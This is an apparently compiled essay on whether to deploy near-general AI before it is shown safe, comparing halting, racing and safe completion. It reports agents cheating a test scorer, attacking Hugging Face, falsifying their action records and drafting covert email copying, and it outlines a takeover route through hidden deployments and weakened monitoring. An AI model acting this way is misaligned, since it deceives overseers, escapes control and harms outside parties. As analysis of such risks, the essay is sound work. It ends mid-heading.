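# Deploying near-general AI before alignment is solved: stopping, racing and safe completion compared

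## What choice does a developer face when capability outruns safety?

The deployment problem is the question of what an AI developer should do when it is close to having a very powerful general system but cannot yet show that the system is safe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it under that name in 2022. Using such a system early could cause a global catastrophe, but waiting could let someone less careful use one first.

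Suppose a laboratory's newest model can do most of the laboratory's research, including writing the code, running experiments and proposing some of the next ones. During testing, the model got round a limit on its network access several times. The engineers know what it did but not why. They trained the model against this behaviour and it stopped, but they do not know whether the tendency is gone or just no longer appears in tests. The laboratory's leaders believe that a rival they consider less careful will have an equally capable model in about six months.

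### Deploying, halting and completing

The laboratory's model is near-general AI, meaning that it does most intellectual work, including much of AI research, at or close to the level of skilled people, but does not yet exceed them at everything. It falls short of superintelligence, which greatly exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The engineers cannot establish that the model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when it is unsupervised or more capable than they are. Its behavior under those last two conditions is the hardest to establish, because the laboratory can test the model only while still supervising it and able to switch it off.

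Deployment means putting a system to real work, either externally, for customers and the public, or internally, where outsiders rarely see it. A laboratory that keeps a model from its customers but uses it to build the next model has therefore already deployed it. Internal deployment carries its own risks. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

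The laboratory has three options. It can deploy now, which counts as racing if it does so at full speed and without adequate safety measures in order to be ahead of the rival. It can halt, meaning it stops building more capable systems. A halt may cover one developer, one country or every country, and may last for a fixed time or indefinitely. The third option is safe completion, in which the laboratory holds the system back from full deployment until it has made the system safe and shown that it is, for instance with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

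Some developers now favour pacing, which means slowing capability progress, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but argued that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely.

In practice the paths overlap, and which one a developer is on depends on how it uses the delay. A halt with an end date becomes safe completion once engineers use the time to work on the fault and the developer restarts only if they fix it. Suppose they need four months to find out why the model got round its network limit. After three weeks they would know no more than before, so a laboratory that waits three weeks and then releases the model has raced. Eight months would be more than enough, but it would exceed the laboratory's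 lead time, which is how long a developer can delay before a rival reaches the same capability. A developer that promises safe completion but sets a standard of proof nobody can meet has halted indefinitely.

### Transition risk and state risk

Comparing the paths means weighing two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from launching a powerful system. Surgery carries this kind of risk, because the patient faces the danger of the anaesthetic once, however long they waited for the appointment. State risk is the chance of catastrophe per year of remaining in a given situation. A family living on a flood plain runs a state risk, because each additional year they stay adds to the chance that they will be flooded.

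For the laboratory, the transition risk is mainly the chance that deployment leads to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. The state risk of holding back is that the rival may launch a worse system, thieves may steal the model, or agents already at work inside the laboratory may misbehave. Some would add ordinary hazards, such as pandemics, that a safe and powerful AI might help prevent.

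If s is the state risk per year, T the number of years of waiting, and p the transition risk that remains at launch, the total chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − s)^T × (1 − p).

Suppose launching today carries a transition risk of 10 per cent, and five years of safety work would cut that to 4 per cent. If the state risk is 1 per cent a year, waiting carries a total risk of about 8.7 per cent and is safer than launching at once. At 2 per cent a year, the total rises to about 13.2 per cent, and launching at once is safer. Nobody knows the true values, and in this example a difference of one percentage point in the annual state risk changes which option is safer.

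The formula also assumes that a successful launch ends the state risk. This is true only if the new system protects people against everyone else's systems. Otherwise, the rival remains, and the laboratory has taken the transition risk while still facing much of the state risk.

### Why capability gets ahead

Developers can measure capability and sell it. They can test a coding model, and customers pay for one that passes. Automatic tests also help with training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

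Alignment is ill-defined and slow to confirm. Karnofsky compared the difficulty to that of King Lear, who had to judge how people would behave once they had power over him, having seen them only without it. When a developer penalises a dangerous action in training, it may remove the tendency, or it may produce a model that avoids the action only where people would catch it. Both results look the same in a test. Karnofsky concluded that making a system safe enough to sell may take much less work, and different work, than making it robustly safe, and that ordinary market pressure pushes a company to do only the work needed to sell it.

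A developer pays for its own safety work, but its competitors also benefit. A rival can adopt a published safety method without paying for the research. If a laboratory delays its model, everyone gains from the lower chance of catastrophe, but only that laboratory loses sales. OpenAI said its September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It proposes shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind.

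Amodei thinks the incentives are less lopsided than this. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence comes from his own experience of recruiting and concerns practices that outsiders can see. A rival may well copy an audit or a published risk analysis to attract staff, but it has much less reason to copy a six-month delay of its best product. Amodei also concedes that being ahead gives a company the most influence over the others but accelerates the field.

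Karnofsky pictured the developers as racing through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all of them. Each company would love to go slowly but hurries because it fears that another will arrive first and take less care. If careful developers simply stopped, the careless ones would end up with the stronger systems, so he did not recommend it. In his view, careful developers need enough power between them to stop the others from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. Even if safety took only about 10 per cent more effort, he thought the situation would be nerve-wracking, because many developers might skip the extra work.

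He argued that, in principle, a developer should deploy when the risks of holding back exceed the risks of going ahead. He recognized that both sides of this comparison depend on information that is hard to get, and that a developer will find it easy to believe its own system is the safer one. In the example, the comparison depends heavily on the leaders' belief that their rival is careless, and the rival's leaders may believe the same of them.

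The dilemma also depends on disputable premises. If tests could reliably reveal misalignment, the laboratory would test the system, repair it and release it, and could show the rival its results. If no rival were close, the laboratory would lose little by waiting. And if systems this powerful were decades away, developers would have time to settle the matter before anyone had to choose.

### How near such systems are

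By November 2026 AI did a large share of the research work at leading developers, but people still directed it and corrected the results. Claims that general AI has arrived go further than the evidence. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence to around that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasted his suggestion with the view of the ARC Prize Foundation, whose test was one of those on which Astra excelled, that a near-perfect score on its puzzles does not prove general intelligence. Measurements of AI's research work are more relevant to near-general AI, and the best of them come from inside two companies.

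METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic working with internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI's help with the research. The models responsible were unreleased. Staff who used the best of them rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the whole company is moving only twice as fast, either those ratings are much too high or something other than staff effort limits the pace.

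The estimate is uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident of this. Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam summarises in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR ruled out only one such input, faster growth in training compute. Outsiders cannot settle the point because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in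 a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others a roadmap for going faster.

OpenAI has published more and claims less. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Success varied with the work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users. Apparently finished work can still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted. And on a measure similar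 to the one behind METR's doubling at Anthropic, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

The best-known measure of AI capability outside the companies is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. In METR's original chart it doubled about every four months. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can be much harder to achieve for longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,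 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Benchmarks also overstate what the models can do. Naam calculates that at 80 per cent reliability AI handles real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in the models' favour. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap was predictable, because METR timed generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The length of task that agents can handle also depends heavily on the reliability required. The same OpenAI agents that manage 16 minutes at 80 per cent succeed almost half the time on tasks of several hours. A laboratory can get a great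 deal of research out of agents that fail half the time if people check the output, but that does not mean it can leave the research to them unsupervised.

For the open-ended tasks in its update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, the tests developers use to look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported. If that weakness lasts, AI will help developers build more capable models faster before it helps them check those models faster.

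A developer may also reach this stage without announcing it, or without being sure of it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered the models it had on 15 July. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They also found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*

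## What happens if the system is deployed anyway?

Suppose the laboratory in the example deploys the model that got round its network limit, because its leaders expect the rival's model in six months. The model may work well for years, but if the fault remains, the damage will depend on where the model is used, what it can access and whether people can still switch it off.

### Where the harm can start

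A model may have more freedom inside the laboratory than any customer would give it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how an unrestricted internal system might be able to read and change its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves), the training of its successors, and the mechanisms people use to oversee it. Staff may also use versions without the safety training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. Apollo was describing a possibility, because when it wrote the report there was no public evidence of how much access companies actually granted.

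Such access matters most when the model helps to build its successor. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes treating most of a developer's research as automated once giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By that point, misaligned agents could sabotage safety work to conceal their own misalignment. Some training methods already use one AI model to judge another's answers, and a misaligned judge could leave harmful behaviour unreported. The next model would then pass its tests despite still having that behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this "hidden alignment debt", which builds up while the models appear safe. In the example, the engineers would be using a model they do not understand to check its replacement.

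Releasing the system to customers puts many more copies to work, in places the developer does not control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. People regained control easily, but the same error in a power grid would be much more serious. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to push AI systems into such settings, with wider permissions. However, a company has stronger reasons to make a public product reliable than an internal one, because customers leave if it fails. Safeguards against misuse are still imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found vulnerabilities in every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

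Someone could also steal the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists hostile states and insiders among the possible thieves and notes that an AI agent could copy a model out of the company. The developer can correct or switch off only the copies it runs. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy and run it anywhere with enough computing power. This danger remains even if the developer holds the model back from customers, because the weights exist as soon as training ends. People might also let a system loose on purpose, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the causes of lost control.

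### Three grades of outcome

Any of these routes can lead to a small accident or a very large one. In the mildest outcome, people notice the failure and correct it. In a bounded disaster, the damage is very large but people eventually regain control. In the worst outcome, they lose control permanently.

The grades resemble those of Stix and colleagues, who searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The mildest grade covers damage up to about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from the US government's threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, and the worst is human extinction. All 12 scenarios caused at least $30 billion of damage, and four ended in extinction.

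However, Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both cost and persistence, and cost is a poor guide to persistence. A group of agents that hid inside a company for a year without damaging anything would cost almost nothing, so it would count as mild. Yet it might be much harder to remove than a fault that closes a bank for a day. Extinction is also narrower than permanent loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that people could survive but remain permanently marginal.

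A bounded disaster can still be terrible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a harm catastrophic when it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and gives the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as examples. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The disaster would still be bounded as long as people could clear out the agents and rebuild.

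Whether people could stop a deployed system depends partly on whether it works against them. Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, several AI systems might compete for electricity too fast for anyone to intervene, but the competition ends once the systems are disconnected from each other. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, suit this kind of failure. An adversarial system may leave dormant copies on other machines and start again once people relax the restrictions. Stopping it may mean isolating networks, then shutting down data centres and, in the extreme case, cutting off power to whole regions.

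Dependence on the model therefore matters as much as detection. A laboratory can switch off a model during a test and lose only an afternoon's work, but a country that runs its hospitals, payments and power supply on the model would harm many people by switching it off. Its leaders might hesitate until leaving it on was doing more harm than switching it off would.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems several times during testing. The publicly reported cases were in the mildest grade, although people were late to correct the largest one.

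On 8 July OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible to complete. Agents looking for ways to cheat found an unauthorised way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

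IBTimes UK reported that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They exposed a limited amount of private data and some internal credentials. OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or the platform's services. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

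Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. They were again trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly expected to check those records, but people rely on the same kind of record to find out what an agent did.

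METR's account is limited to about a week and leaves out earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. The data was missing some of the activity, and there was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except in the places it marked.

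AISI had a smaller incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

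AISI concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", but could not say how likely it would be in other conditions. It was also unsure how far the agent had treated the exercise as fiction. The same doubt applies to other cases. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. TechRadar noted that in some of the year's incidents models broke through their isolation, while in others a configuration error had left the internet open and the instructions described a simulation. When an agent mistakes a real company for a simulated one, giving it better information may help more than improving its goals.

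By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reported that the company suspected, but was not certain, that this was a side effect of safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

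Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls these "significant loss of control events". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining control, so they would not qualify under its definition. In July people regained control only after the attack was over. It wound down on 12 and 13 July after many of the agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI did not detect unusual activity until the 19th. AISI reacted much faster, but it found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

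The incidents therefore show that people can correct failures of this size, but not what would happen if the agents tried to escape correction. The July agents aimed their deception at a scorer and made little effort to hide from human investigators. METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

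### The argument for irreversible loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the starkest case for the worst grade in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding of AI would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, summarises much of the reasoning but presents it as a set of intuitions, without a full defence.

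The argument depends on three premises being true at once: the system's goals differ from those its developers intended, it can act on those goals, and people cannot correct it in time. The argument also concerns superintelligence, which the laboratory in the example does not have. A near-general model would have to help build a more capable successor to bring about the same result, or run as so many copies with such wide access that it did not need one.

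### Would its goals be wrong?

Training adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more until the model's behaviour scores well, and nobody can then edit the weights by hand to install a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems, such as preventing users from talking models into forbidden answers or models from exploiting loopholes in their tests. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that the harder problem of alignment will not be solved in time.

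Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two ways a model could end up with the wrong goal. The developer may reward the wrong thing by mistake, or the model may learn to behave well in training for a reason that doesn't apply outside it, such as pleasing the people who rate it. Even a slightly wrong goal could matter, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A model running a research programme for months might resist shutdown because it could not finish the work otherwise. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it remains a hypothesis.

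Critics can reply that current training produces systems that mostly comply. The great majority of AISI's 122 runs went as intended, and in July most of OpenAI's agents never used the message board. One agent that did learn of the attack judged it malicious and declined to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of METR's report on LessWrong. The agents that misbehaved were still trying to pass their test. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", and AISI likewise attributed its agents' actions to their pursuit of the task. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. If that is the whole problem, clearer limits and solvable tasks should fix much of it.

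But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and the July agents recognised that their attack was out of scope. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares make: present training produces systems that sometimes put success at a task above the limits on it. It does not show that these systems have lasting aims of their own. A low rate of misbehaviour does not make deployment safe for a company running tens of thousands of agents, since a small minority of agents was enough for the attack on Hugging Face.

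### Could it act on them?

To escape correction, a system would need to keep running somewhere its developer could not reach. In AISI's tests of self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep the copy running, the success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* nevertheless found it plausible that agents inside AI companies could start the small rogue deployments described earlier. The July agents later reached milestones together that none could have reached alone.

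An AI system that can pass a test of self-replication is still a long way from holding power over people. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots among the things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide. People run all of these today. Agents that took over servers would still depend on people for electricity, and people could cut it off.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her personal view of a route around this obstacle. Agents first set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company. They then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models into their group. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to these models, until the group effectively controls the company and the development of future systems. By then, governments and armed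 forces may also depend on those systems, which would let the group seize physical power. People give the agents access for ordinary commercial reasons, so the agents do not have to build factories or conquer a power grid.

Cotra thought that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, and that the incident was more than halfway to a full takeover beginning with the company. "Halfway" is a judgement, since no scale exists for measuring it. Readers doubted that most of the ways they could imagine AI seizing power would be possible in six months, and one took her forecast to cover only the first step. The later steps also require the company to keep extending access while its own systems mislead it, so an audit or a suspicious engineer could end the sequence at any point.

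### Could people correct it in time?

People usually make technology safer by learning from its failures. Scher and colleagues argue that this will not work for superintelligence, because the hardest alignment problems may appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Testing beforehand may not reveal those problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models distinguished tests from real use more often than they had a year before, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected until after deployment.

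Faster progress would make the problem worse. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond argues that human delays used to leave time between models for researchers to study the latest one and for society to adapt. Once AI systems do all of AI research, he expects capabilities to advance at least as much every 24 hours as they recently did in three to six months. No company has shown that it has reached that stage. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was roughly double the earlier pace, which is far below the pace Hammond forecasts.

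If progress is slower than Hammond expects, failures may come gradually, giving people a chance to respond to each one. The July attack led to public reports by OpenAI and METR within seven weeks, and it exposed weaknesses that engineers could repair. Dean Ball, a policy writer who also favours preparing to slow AI development, thinks that with even moderate prudence things will probably go extremely well. He points out that even a modest effort by an entire advanced civilisation is enormous. Mowshowitz replies that Ball can be this confident because he does not expect the kind of superintelligence that others fear.

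Gradual change can also make correction harder. The Singapore Consensus discusses the possibility that AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. No single step has to look like a failure, but each can make people more dependent on systems they would later have to switch off.

Institutions can prepare for this. Gruetzemacher recommends physical controls for shutting down power plants quickly, hardware that cannot run autonomous systems without human authorisation, and reserves of food and medicine so that people could get by if a government cut off networks. These measures can be taken before alignment is solved. They would also make a takeover attempt less likely to succeed, which might deter a system capable of weighing its chances. They are mostly proposals, though, and would do less against a system that people did not know they needed to stop.

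Other AI systems might help with detection. A developer can use one model to watch another, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts from the July incident. The same incident shows how this defence could fail, because agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate began cooperating within hours of finding one another. A monitoring model protects people only if it does not join the agents it watches, and a developer that cannot yet tell whether its main system is aligned may have the same difficulty with the monitor.

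## Is the danger greatest at the intermediate stage?

At the intermediate stage, a laboratory has a model that can do most of its research, but nobody can show that the model is safe. People who call this the most dangerous stage may mean one of three things. Some mean that risk peaks at intermediate capability, because weak systems can do little harm and finished, aligned ones would avoid doing any. Some mean that partial alignment can be worse than none, because a system with a nearly right goal may bring about something worse than extinction. Others mean that stopping halfway would leave the world with dangerous near-general systems and no trustworthy ones.

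Each claim could be true without the others, and they lead to different advice. If risk peaks in the middle, the laboratory should not stay there longer than it has to. If partial alignment is worse than none, it should be especially wary of a model it has almost aligned. The danger of stopping halfway counts against a permanent halt, but not against a delay that ends with a safe system.

### Does risk fall again as capability grows?

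Risk peaks at the intermediate stage only if alignment catches up as AI becomes more capable. A chatbot that cannot finish a day's work alone could not take over a company, whatever its aims. A near-general system with the wrong aims may have both the ability and the motive. A superintelligence that shared its users' aims could take over far more but would have no reason to. If capability grows and alignment does not, the superintelligence is the most dangerous of the three.

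*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after a curve on which a problem such as pollution first worsens and then improves as a country grows richer. On this curve, people notice the growing risk of extinction and put more effort into safety, and the risk eventually falls unless something such as a failure to coordinate prevents it. The paper's own calculations, however, use two versions of the risk that both keep rising with consumption, although one has an upper limit.

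The same kind of model can even support haste. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster growth raises the annual risk until people have developed safety far enough. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may still be worthwhile, because people become rich enough to turn to safety sooner and so spend fewer years at risk. This gives a developer no reason to hurry if it will not turn to safety once it reaches that point.

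The economist Li Gan has modelled the stage directly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a company from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The main figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These are illustrative judgements, and other forecasters give much lower figures. In Gan's model, the danger at any moment is

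[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the current model, and h(F) is the danger per month of running it, which is a state risk. Each step up to a stronger model carries a danger of k(F), which acts like a transition risk spread over many small launches. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.7 in S halves the danger. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk. It helps only if S grows in the meantime, because otherwise the steps are just as dangerous.

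If the company spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety research, the danger rises throughout the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe starts at about 0.5 per cent a month and ends at a level that would give about 70 per cent if it lasted a full month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Gan assumes the danger then ends, for example because an AI that is better than the top experts and still under control can help align its successors. The model itself therefore produces no peak in the middle.

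Gan also calculates how much safety research would have to reduce the danger. Suppose a regulator limits the combined danger from three leading companies to about 5 per cent a month. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, which is too long if a rival could overtake the company in 30. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

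The Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not expect safety to catch up unless governments halt development, and it calls extinction the default outcome in *The Problem*. On that view, the intermediate stage is dangerous mainly because of what follows.

### Can a nearly right goal be worse than a wrong one?

Brian Tomasik's near-miss argument, set out on his website Reducing Suffering, concerns alignment that falls just short of success. An AI that almost shared human values might create enormous numbers of minds that people would care about and give them terrible lives, whereas one that cared only about making paperclips would have no interest in creating people or animals.

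His simplest example is an AI with a perfect description of human values, V. An error reverses the sign, so the AI pursues −V, which is by definition the worst outcome people could imagine. He compares this to a mistake during the 2016 US presidential election. A member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff later said he had meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The attackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

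In a less extreme example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression or other severe illnesses. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind in this case than in the sign-error case, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering.

He draws the risk of a near miss as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research increases. This curve is separate from the one for capability. A near miss is impossible with no research, because nothing points the AI towards human values, and with perfect research, because the AI does not miss. In between, more research may raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak people are on.

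How much this matters depends on what a person values. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, giving an AI that goal would do more harm than good, on average, if the chance of a sign error were above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has not settled on a view. Someone who also values happiness would weigh the small chance of a sign error against the large benefits of success.

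Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI that partly shared human values might avoid creating the worst agony, whereas a paperclip-making AI would simulate suffering minds if that helped its work. Some near misses might also distort the AI's idea of a mind so much that it created very few minds.

Yudkowsky addressed the same concern in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an entry for the reference site Arbital. He argued that designers should keep an AI far from any design that could produce a hyperexistential risk, which he defined as an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. An AI that pursues V is only a small error away from one that pursues −V. Such an AI also gives a blackmailer a precise description of the worst possible threat.

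Designers could guard against a flipped sign in the AI's goals by telling it that the worst thing in the universe is a harmless event, such as the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe in that paper. Yudkowsky thought this would fail because the AI would realise that the event was likely only if its goals described it, and would leave the description out of its successor. He preferred to give an early system limited tasks and no full account of human values. People labelling examples for it could use the same label for death and for anything worse.

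One reader replied on Arbital that a system can hardly learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since valuing something means preferring it to something else. The objection applies strongly to current models because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing. The laboratory's model therefore contains much of the information Yudkowsky wanted to leave out, but that does not mean it has a single goal whose sign an error could reverse.

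Yudkowsky thought AI was much less likely to cause fates worse than death than extinction, which is only a small error away for any AI powerful enough to be very useful. He still wanted designers to avoid even tiny chances of such fates because they are so bad. The near-miss argument therefore gives the laboratory a reason to care about how a repair might fail, but little reason to think a failed repair would likely lead to a fate worse than death.

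A more common position is that partial alignment is about as dangerous as none. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could behave well 95 per cent of the time for reasons that would not lead to a good outcome once it became powerful. They think skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, so alignment would not have to be perfect.

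An AI could also match its developers' values exactly and still cause suffering on a huge scale. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful systems with society's present values could lock in society's moral mistakes. Better engineering would not solve this, because the fault would lie in the values.

### What remains if development stops halfway?

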